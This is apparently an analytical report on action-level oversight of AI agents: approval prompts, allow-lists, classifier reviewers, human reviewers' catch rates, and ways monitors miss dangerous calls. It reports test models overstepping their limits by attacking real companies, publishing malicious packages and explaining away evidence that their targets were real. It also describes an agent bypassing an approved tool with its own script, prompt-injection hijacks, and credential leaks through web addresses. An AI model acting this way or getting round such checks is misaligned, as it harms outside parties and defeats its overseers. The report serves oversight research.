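# Why approving an AI agent's actions one by one can fail: tool use, planning, memory, delegation and opacity

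## What action-level oversight is and what it assumes

Action-level oversight is a way of controlling an AI agent in which a person or a program approves, blocks or audits its actions one at a time. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), most agents in production use have points at which an operator can inspect a proposed action and then approve, reject or correct it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene and to override or reverse a system's outputs. Asking a person before each action is the most obvious way to meet this requirement.

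An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses, step by step, which actions to take towards a goal someone has set. An action is one step with an effect outside the model, such as a payment, a file change, a message or a command. To act, the agent calls a tool, any outside function available to it, such as a database query, an email program or a code interpreter. Older automation also called outside functions, but in an order fixed by a programmer. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that an agent's language model decides which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the task is under way. Two runs of the same task can take different steps, and the paper reports some runs of a handful of steps and others of thousands.

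### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the actions that the text requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles the context, which is the text the model works from: general instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the computer it is running on, and the user's request. It sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, a short structured text containing the tool's name and inputs. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool.

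In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in the file that introduces a code project to newcomers. The model requests a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the context, which the model uses to make its next request. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has added the diagram. The user sees one question and one reply, but Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls between them.

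In this design, the model outputs requests for actions and the harness executes them. Action-level oversight depends on this separation, because it lets a reviewer check each request before the harness executes it.

### The forms it takes

The approval prompt is the most familiar form. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) breaks the episode down: the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. What the reviewer ought to see, on the advice of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is the action, the agent's reasons for it, what will change and how to undo it. The same guide would keep such prompts for a minority of actions. Searches and calculations run freely. A sent email produces a notice afterwards, so that the user can undo it. Only steps such as deleting data or sending money must wait for explicit approval. (Counting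 a sent email as something the user can undo is generous, since the recipient may already have read it.)

An allow-list replaces the person's answer with a rule written in advance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users can write rules that block a tool call, ask the user for approval or allow the call. The harness checks the rules in that order and applies the first that matches. Because the harness enforces the rules, an instruction in the prompt can influence which calls the model attempts but not which calls are allowed.

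In a third form, another model reviews the actions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a setting in which a separate classifier checks actions before they run and blocks those that exceed the user's request or appear to stem from hostile text the agent has read. Recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode by default, so the classifier is the main reviewer unless the user changes the setting. Routine file reads and ordinary edits in the working folder skip the check. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness goes back to asking the user. The classifier uses the user's messages and many of the earlier tool calls as well as the pending action, but it still approves or blocks one action at a time. Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

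OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a counterpart in Codex. A reviewer agent may let low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed, but it requires sufficient user authorisation for high-risk actions and refuses critical-risk ones. If the review process itself fails, the action does not run.

The last form is the audit of individual log entries. Codex can export a record of each approval, refusal and tool result, though the export is off by default. An auditor who reads the entries later can find a violation but cannot prevent it. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a company may have no other choice when it uses an outside supplier's agent and receives logs but cannot intercept the agent's actions.

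Operators mix these forms. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes a common pattern in which the agent runs by itself and is halted only by a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. The agent's degree of freedom is then a harness setting that the operator can change for each task or tool.

### Controls that resemble it

Approving a plan is different from approving each action. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent may read and explore but, in most sessions, may not edit anything until the user has approved a written plan. The user then chooses whether to review each edit or switch to the classifier mode, in which ordinary edits in the working folder go through without review. The two kinds of approval catch different errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot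 catch a wrong input in a low-level call. For example, a user might approve the sound plan "Pay the March invoices", and the agent might then send one of the payments to the wrong account.

Limiting permissions works even earlier, by removing options before the agent makes any request. OpenAI separates permissions from approval in Codex. The sandbox, a closed-off environment, determines what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. The two can overlap, because a rule that bars a tool outright has the same effect as withholding permission. Kaptein and colleagues therefore group lists of permitted tools with access control. A useful test for action-level oversight is whether each request gets its own decision.

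Judging outcomes means inspecting the result without reviewing each step. For example, a programmer might let an agent edit files freely, then read through the combined changes before accepting them.

### Where the method comes from

Writers on oversight often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which a human in the loop intervenes directly inside the decision cycle and a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when necessary. The clerk who must answer a prompt is in the loop, while the supervisor who watches a running log, ready to stop the system, is on it. When a classifier decides whether to allow each action, no human is in the loop for those actions, but the oversight is still action-level.

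Both phrases are older than AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues trace the current practice to several traditions. One is aviation, where the person in the loop is meant to prevent unintended harm. *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots about how much a cockpit system should do unasked. The pilots strongly preferred "management by consent", under which the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, and the reason they cited most was control. Their preference shifted towards letting the automation start actions by itself when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less.

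Another tradition is the authorisation of weapons, where the person's task is to give or withhold an order. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. It also cites a White House policy that forbids agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop in actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

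The third tradition comes from machine learning, where people label data and correct outputs, partly so that developers can train the next model on the corrections. Before language models, a person overseeing such a system reviewed a single output, mainly to check whether it was correct. Mitchell and colleagues give a prediction or a risk score as examples of such outputs.

Case-by-case review suited systems of that kind because a person who reviewed each output had reviewed everything the system did. For example, a loan officer might receive a single risk score for an applicant, and nothing happens until the officer decides. Gains in accuracy had already made such models harder to explain, so the officer may not know how the model arrived at the score, but can check it against the applicant's file. Reviewing everything is much harder when a single request sets off hundreds of actions.

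### The six assumptions

Action-level oversight can prevent harm only if six things are true of the system, the reviewer and the setting. These points appear separately and under various names in the literature, and the list below is this report's own way of ordering them.

- *Exposure*: every consequential action reaches the reviewer before it takes effect. An email assistant meets this condition if it can only save drafts and a person must press "send".
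- *Legibility*: the reviewer can tell from what is shown what the action will do. A command to delete a folder is legible when it spells out the folder's full path. Claude Code's classifier blocks some forced deletions whose target is only a placeholder, and the block clears once the agent writes out the actual path.
- *Locality*: the reviewer can judge whether an action is acceptable from that action and the present request alone. If an outgoing email to a stranger contains a customer's social security number, the fault is visible in the email.
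- *Authority*: the action traces back to a person who was entitled to order it and did. The owner of a code project who types an instruction to overwrite one named branch, meaning one line of the project's history, has plainly ordered that step. Permission to "overwrite" in general would not satisfy Claude Code's classifier.
- *Attention*: the reviewer has the time, skill and vigilance to judge each action. An editor who approves two changes a day to a website on her own subject has all of them.
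- *Correction*: a refusal prevents the harm, or a later reversal undoes it. Programmers who save their work in small, separate versions can roll back a bad edit, and OpenAI advises Codex users to work in this way.

The forms of oversight do not depend equally on all six assumptions. An audit of log entries does not meet the exposure assumption, because the auditor sees actions only after they happen, so it can protect only where someone can still reverse the damage. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange notification rather than control if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks. An allow-list does not require anyone to be vigilant when the agent acts, but its author must have foreseen the cases.

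Kaptein and colleagues' discussion of human approval partly overlaps with the list. They grant that approval can establish whether a specific action is acceptable when the agent proposes it, but they doubt that it can show whether the earlier steps already contain a violation, which is a doubt about locality. They also ask whether reviewers can manage the number of requests and whether a hurried reviewer does more than rubber-stamp them, which are doubts about attention.

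Attention depends mainly on the reviewer, and better training, shorter shifts or an automated reviewer that doesn't tire might improve it. The other five depend largely on what the system does, what it reveals and how the organisation has arranged the work around it.

### An accounts-payable assistant

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to process supplier invoices. The assistant reads each invoice, picks out the supplier, amount and bank account, and fills in a payment form. It has no other tools and keeps no memory between invoices. A clerk checks each form against the invoice and the purchase order, then presses "pay" or "reject". Perhaps thirty invoices arrive on an ordinary day. This follows the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which lists sending money among the actions that must wait for approval.

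All six assumptions hold here. Only the clerk's button releases money, so every payment reaches the clerk first. The form states the payee, the account and the amount, and a bank transfer does nothing beyond what those entries describe. The purchase order names the manager who ordered the goods, and the company has appointed the clerk to release payments. A trained clerk has enough time to check each of the thirty forms properly. If the clerk rejects a form, the money does not move.

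Locality can depend on showing the reviewer a record of earlier decisions. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, it looks proper both times, and a clerk who saw only the form might pay it twice. If the accounting system marks each invoice as paid or unpaid on the same screen, the clerk can decide each case without remembering earlier ones.

The clerk also doesn't need to know why the assistant filled in the form as it did, because the invoice and the purchase order are enough to check whether the payment is right. At this stage the assistant only advises, since nothing happens until the clerk decides.

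The company might then extend the assistant by connecting more tools, letting it plan a month of payments, having it remember suppliers between sessions or allowing it to pass work to other agents. It might also come to rely on decisions whose reasons nobody can check against the documents. Which of these features makes which assumption fail? Would a perfect reviewer, who never tires and knows the business thoroughly, repair the failure?

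## Whether a reviewer can judge every action

Even the most careful reviewer would approve a harmful action if the request contained no sign of the harm. Approval is a failure of attention only when the sign is visible and the reviewer misses or ignores it. A fair test of attention therefore uses requests whose danger is plain to anyone who reads them.

### A planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this kind. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, where they answered Claude Code's permission prompts as they came up. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated,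 but not which behaviour was under test.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier that reviews the agent's actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. That leaves 137 that both stopped and 110 that neither did.

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the ones it missed (6 of 116). The numbers are small, but commands that get past the classifier seem more likely than most to get past a person too, so a human reviewer may be a weak second line of defence.

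Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people keep answering prompts but stop reading them closely. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

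It is unclear how far the 13.6% carries over to ordinary work. Anthropic makes the product, ran the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so the result suits the company. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a test environment were wiped, so they had less reason to read each command. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

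Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares people tested early with different people tested late. If careful testers worked slowly and reached fewer prompts, part of the fall came from having fewer of them among those tested late. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the false alarm rate.

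### Reviewers in two other experiments

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 unpaid volunteers twelve decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the action's exact inputs, the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Those who saw the same facts combined into one statement of the consequence approved 24.2%, but with twenty people per display, the difference between these last two groups may be due to chance.

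Most of that improvement came from volunteers being able to see more, not from closer attention. The study's cleanest measure of attention is how often they approved requests whose fault is evident from the proposed action itself, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient. Volunteers with the full log approved 10 of 40 such requests even though the restriction was in front of them, and those with the assembled display approved 7 of 40.

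Volunteers also took longer to decide when they had more information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the assembled display. At 33 seconds per decision, a task with two hundred tool calls would take almost two hours to review. The better-informed volunteers also rejected slightly more legitimate requests. The approval rate for these requests fell from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85.8% with the assembled display.

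In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people from outside the software industry on everyday errands. A simulated agent proposed 18 actions over a day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

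For another 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. Having fewer prompts did not make these participants more careful. They approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who decided on every action. A further group wrote standing rules before the day began. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

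Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. More than four in five participants in each group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight when asked, and many travellers would want that. Yan's labels record whether the task called for an action, which can differ from whether the user minds it.

Anthropic's testers caught about one bad request in seven, while people given ordinary prompts in these two experiments caught around half. The studies differ in people, tasks and stakes, so the gap may have several causes, but a likely one is how often bad requests appeared. Unsafe requests made up half of Hossain and colleagues' trials and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, so participants had frequent reminders that some requests were bad. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request in a whole session, which is closer to working life.

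### Approval in daily use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A flawless reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show whether users review carefully. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

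The company contrasts this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. This shows that users are willing to refuse the agent, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with. A user may reject one because it takes the wrong approach or leaves out a feature, whereas a request to run the test suite is hard to object to. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also describes developers who concentrate on the planning stage so that they have less to supervise later.

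Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let every action through automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups.

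Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people learn, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It therefore argues against rules that require a person to approve every action.

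The interruption rate cannot show whether this is a loss of oversight or a better kind of oversight. Someone who approves every step has no need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next prompt instead. Interruptions could therefore rise among people who auto-approve even if they watch less closely than before. Anthropic mentions two further explanations in a footnote: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each step.

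The most common reasons users interrupt an agent also have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

Interviews cast further doubt on active watching. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely followed an agent in real time. Most never looked at its reasoning as it ran. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. They put their effort into planning with the agent beforehand and checking its output afterwards, and one developer read and approved every line of code. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and agents have changed a good deal since, so the interviews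 can't establish how common this way of working is.

On this evidence, experienced users still oversee their agents, but mostly by reviewing the plan and the finished work. This is often sensible for code, because tests can expose a bad edit while it is still easy to undo. It is more dangerous for actions such as payments, where an interruption may come after the money has left the account. In a sample of about a million tool calls made through its developer interface, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so people are learning to supervise agents mostly on work where mistakes can be undone.

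### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As an automated system does more, its human operator loses skill and awareness, and so is poorly prepared to intervene when it matters most.

Applied to agents, the argument is roughly that an agent produces more steps than a person can follow, so the person falls back on quick judgements. These are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Because the agent seldom needs correcting, the person loses track of the state of the work and, over time, loses the skill to do it unaided. If developers train new models on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward agents for confident summaries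 and simplified plans that are easy to accept.

The evidence is strongest for hurried approval, which is well documented for agents and supported by the decline among Anthropic's testers. It is thinner for the shortcuts people take, though Mitchell and colleagues can cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. The evidence is thinnest for the loss of awareness, and comes mainly from decades of research into older automation.

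On the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of AI assistance in general, including one that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help is a different task from supervising an agent. They describe the effect on training as a potential feedback loop, which remains a hypothesis.

Fatigue, bias and lost skill have different remedies. A tired reviewer recovers after a break, but a rested expert may still trust a system that has been right many times, and a reviewer who has lost the skill needs to practise the task. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, regularly work without AI, and write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. They also recommend planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output to test whether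 the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's dangerous command in effect tested reviewers in this way.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and the user must follow it through a whole plan. This is a good reason to think the task is harder, but it gives little reason to think that people cannot learn it. Users interrupt agents more as they gain experience, which is ambiguous evidence but does not look like people withdrawing from oversight. Settling the matter would take a study that follows the same reviewers for months and plants errors along the way.

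### Handing the review to a program

A program does not get bored, so it could review the actions instead of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how the company's classifier does this. Actions that the harness does not exempt, such as shell commands and web requests, go first to a fast filter, which answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, it runs. If the filter blocks it, a slower check reasons step by step about the same material and either confirms the block or lifts it. Neither stage receives the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

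Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the oversteps. Adding the slower check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This trade is unavoidable because the slower check runs only on actions the filter has flagged, so it can lift a block but never add one. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, adding the slower check raised misses from 1.8% to 5.7%.

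The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the deletion or overwriting but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Being more alert to danger would not prevent these mistakes, because they are about what the user authorised. Yan cites a similar result from AmPermBench, a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents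 exceeding their authority when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

Anthropic reported further tests in August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try to hijack agents with hostile text hidden in what they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with auto mode.

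That last result is weaker evidence about the classifier than it seems, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a better measure of what an automated reviewer can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time when it ran with full access and 5.8% of the time under a version of Codex's reviewer agent that OpenAI has since replaced.

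Data from real use point in the same direction as the controlled study. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and a model did the grading.

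The March post calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action by hand, and Anthropic still wants users to review high-stakes changes themselves. This reliance on human review is hard to reconcile with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if high-stakes actions are few and the reviewer has time for them.

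### Ten thousand calls

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and 20 of them are dangerous. The 20 is an assumption that makes the arithmetic easy. The published rates then give the following expected numbers.

| Reviewer | Dangerous calls stopped | Dangerous calls let through | Ordinary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at the testers' average rate | 2.7 | 17.3 | not reported |
| The fast filter alone | 18.7 | 1.3 | 848 |
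| The filter and the slower check | 16.6 | 3.4 | 40 |

The slower check lets through about two more dangerous calls but spares the user some 800 false alarms, which is probably a good tradeoff. Only about 2% of the alarms from the filter alone would be genuine, and a person reviewing all 867 would soon approve everything. About 29% of the blocks are genuine when both parts are running. A false alarm also does little harm, since the agent is told why the call was refused and usually finds another way.

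Having a person read the calls the classifier has passed would achieve very little here. At 33 seconds a call, this would take more than 90 hours. If the person caught the same share of the classifier's misses as Anthropic's testers did (6 in 116), they would catch about 0.2 more dangerous calls on average.

These figures depend on the assumption that 20 calls in 10,000 are dangerous. If only 2 are, the classifier lets one through roughly every 30,000 calls, and about 96% of its blocks are false alarms. If hostile text has taken control of the agent and 200 are dangerous, 34 get through. The rates also don't measure severity, so one of the 3.4 misses could be a lost scratch file or a deleted customer database.

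The accounts-payable clerk can review thirty forms a day in fifteen minutes, at half a minute each, and is much better placed to judge every action than someone who supervises 10,000 calls. But if one form in a thousand is wrong, the clerk encounters an error about once every seven weeks, and may have stopped looking for errors by then.

The company can find out by occasionally planting a false invoice, or by checking whether review times shrink while approvals stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people work to satisfy it. If the clerk misses the planted invoices, smaller batches or a second reader may be enough, because the screen shows everything needed to spot the error.

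## Tool use: actions whose effects the request does not show

The accounts-payable clerk can catch a false invoice because the payment form shows everything the payment will do. Many of an agent's requests don't show their full effects. A command may name a file, a job or a web address, and its effect depends on what that file, job or address contains when the harness runs the command. How much a request leaves out depends mostly on the kind of tool.

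### Three kinds of tool

A read-only tool, such as a text search, retrieves information and changes nothing, so Claude Code lets file reads skip its classifier. Reading can still be risky because a document can contain hostile instructions that influence what the agent does next. Some tools only appear to be read-only. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to someone else's computer, and an agent can put a password in that address. Claude Code therefore checks web fetches, and Anthropic's test set of data leaks included credentials hidden in web addresses.

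A tool with a fixed effect does one known thing to a target that the agent names, as in "pay invoice 417". The reviewer has to check only the target, but even that can be hard. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. A request to approve that deletion shows the action but not whose job it is. Similarly, a reviewer can't fully check "pay invoice 417" unless the screen also shows the payee, the amount and the bank account that the tool will look up.

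General tools, such as a shell or a code interpreter, carry out whatever instructions the agent gives them. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about an action's effect from the tool's name, because the effect depends on the program the agent runs.

### What approving a script approves

Suppose an agent asks for permission to run a script called "reconcile". Whoever approves the request approves every instruction in the file. The script may be two hundred lines long, load other files, or download and run more code. Displaying the full text helps when the script is short, but the effect can still depend on data the script has not yet read. For example, an instruction to delete every record marked as a duplicate might remove three records or three thousand.

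Kaptein and colleagues say that an agent that can run code has a potentially unbounded range of behaviours. In their example, an organisation controls an agent's email through an approved tool, but the agent writes a helper program that sends email directly. Nobody has listed this program as a tool, and the approval rules for the approved tool don't apply to it. A reviewer could check every request made through the approved tool and still miss emails the agent sends through its own program. They wrote in March 2026 that most agents in company use did not have unrestricted code execution, so this risk does not yet apply to all agents.

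An automated reviewer can catch some effects that a request does not show. When an agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic's classifier judges the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. It can do this because it sees the earlier tool call that created the script. The classifier also treats a chain of commands as one action. In the design Anthropic described in March, it did not receive the results of tool calls, so it would have had less information about a script that the agent had found on the computer. One of its default rules blocks code copied from outside projects, which covers some of these cases.

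Many people no longer review an agent's use of general tools. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python". Such a rule names only one program, but that program can run any Python code, and Anthropic regards these rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

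Anthropic does not say whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about a quarter of all active users wrote such a rule. Auto mode drops these broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter, though Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to drop will always be incomplete.

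### The same request in different surroundings

A reviewer may understand every word of a command but not know enough about where it will run to judge its effects. For example, a routine code upload to a team's repository becomes a leak if that repository is public. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. When a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives a summary of what has changed. Anthropic added this information after Apollo Research's attacks and credits it with most of the classifier's subsequent improvement.

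A request can also name a role without showing what the role allows. In another of Anthropic's examples, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role that grants full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The classifier blocked the request. A person who did not know what the role included would have had no reason to object.

### Test agents that reached real organisations

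In several incidents in 2026, the missing fact was that a supposed simulation was connected to the internet. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and some broke into the systems of real organisations.

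Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents the company found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

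OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website, again because the site's name matched a fictional target's. Meta also disclosed a case and, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), said that its model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but Google did not confirm this until September. Google said that the model stopped each time and that the three companies had been told. It said it had seen no need to disclose the incidents publicly because the model had done no damage.

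These cases differ from tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human error and says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular gave no total for the incidents and that security experts complained Irregular's account left key questions unanswered.

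Nobody was approving individual actions in Anthropic's runs. A reviewer would have seen a request to break into the named target, as the exercise required. The request could not have shown that the network was live, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew at the time.

The models had better evidence than the prompt gave them. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. It now blames recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away signs that its targets are real.

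The company reran the models from points within the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 kept going until the evidence was unambiguous. But when separate copies of Mythos 5 read single tool results without the earlier history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

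This is a reason to check steps individually, provided that the reviewer sees results as well as requests. Claude Code's classifier, in its March design, is not given results, because hostile text in them could mislead it. Withholding results to protect the reviewer from manipulation also removes some of the evidence about where an action will take effect.

Anthropic also found that the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. This is weaker support for action-level oversight than it seems, because a classifier can block a break-in without distinguishing real targets from simulated ones. Irregular notes that most classifiers also flag the attacks its exercises are meant to include. Blocking every attack would have protected the outside companies but also stopped the test.

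### Harm after harmless instructions

A computer-use agent operates the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person would, so it can use almost any program on the machine. It may ask to click a point on the screen, but the effect depends on which button is there.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for ordinary instructions that lead such agents to do damage. They started from 66 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. For each task, a language model proposed a harm that could plausibly occur, then reworded the instruction slightly to make the harm more likely without asking for it. Three other models checked that the new wording was still realistic and harmless, which produced 361 starting instructions. An agent then carried out each task, and if it did no harm, the system revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times.

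In one case, a user wanted a restricted account for remote access, and the agent enabled password logins across the whole system, which weakened its security. Other agents deleted far too much after a vague request to clean up. The researchers counted only cases in which the agent worked deliberately towards the harmful result, not slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save".

On tasks within the operating system, the search found harmful behaviour from 72.5% of the starting instructions with Claude 4.5 Haiku, 81.6% with OpenAI's Operator and 85% with Claude 4.5 Opus. On tasks that used several programs, the figures were 60.8%, 67.8% and 86.7%. About a tenth of the instructions given to Haiku led to harm that the automated judge rated high or critical. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The Opus figures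 come from a smaller sample of 120 instructions.

The method keeps revising an instruction until something goes wrong, so these are not rates for everyday use. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one revision. Human annotators confirmed only about four in five of the harms that the automated judge reported, which would lower Haiku's 72.5% to roughly 58%.

The weakness appears in more than one model. After finding the instructions on some agents, Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed ones to seven others. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the instructions led to harm in at least one of three attempts.

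The study had no human approving actions, so it cannot show how many of these harms a reviewer would have stopped. But it shows that when a request is harmless, that is poor evidence that the action is harmless too. For example, a reviewer who knows that the user wanted a restricted account still has to recognise that one changed setting applies to everyone.

### What a later correction can undo

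The chance of undoing an action depends on where its effect went. Anthropic grades harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0, because the user can fully reverse it. Deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

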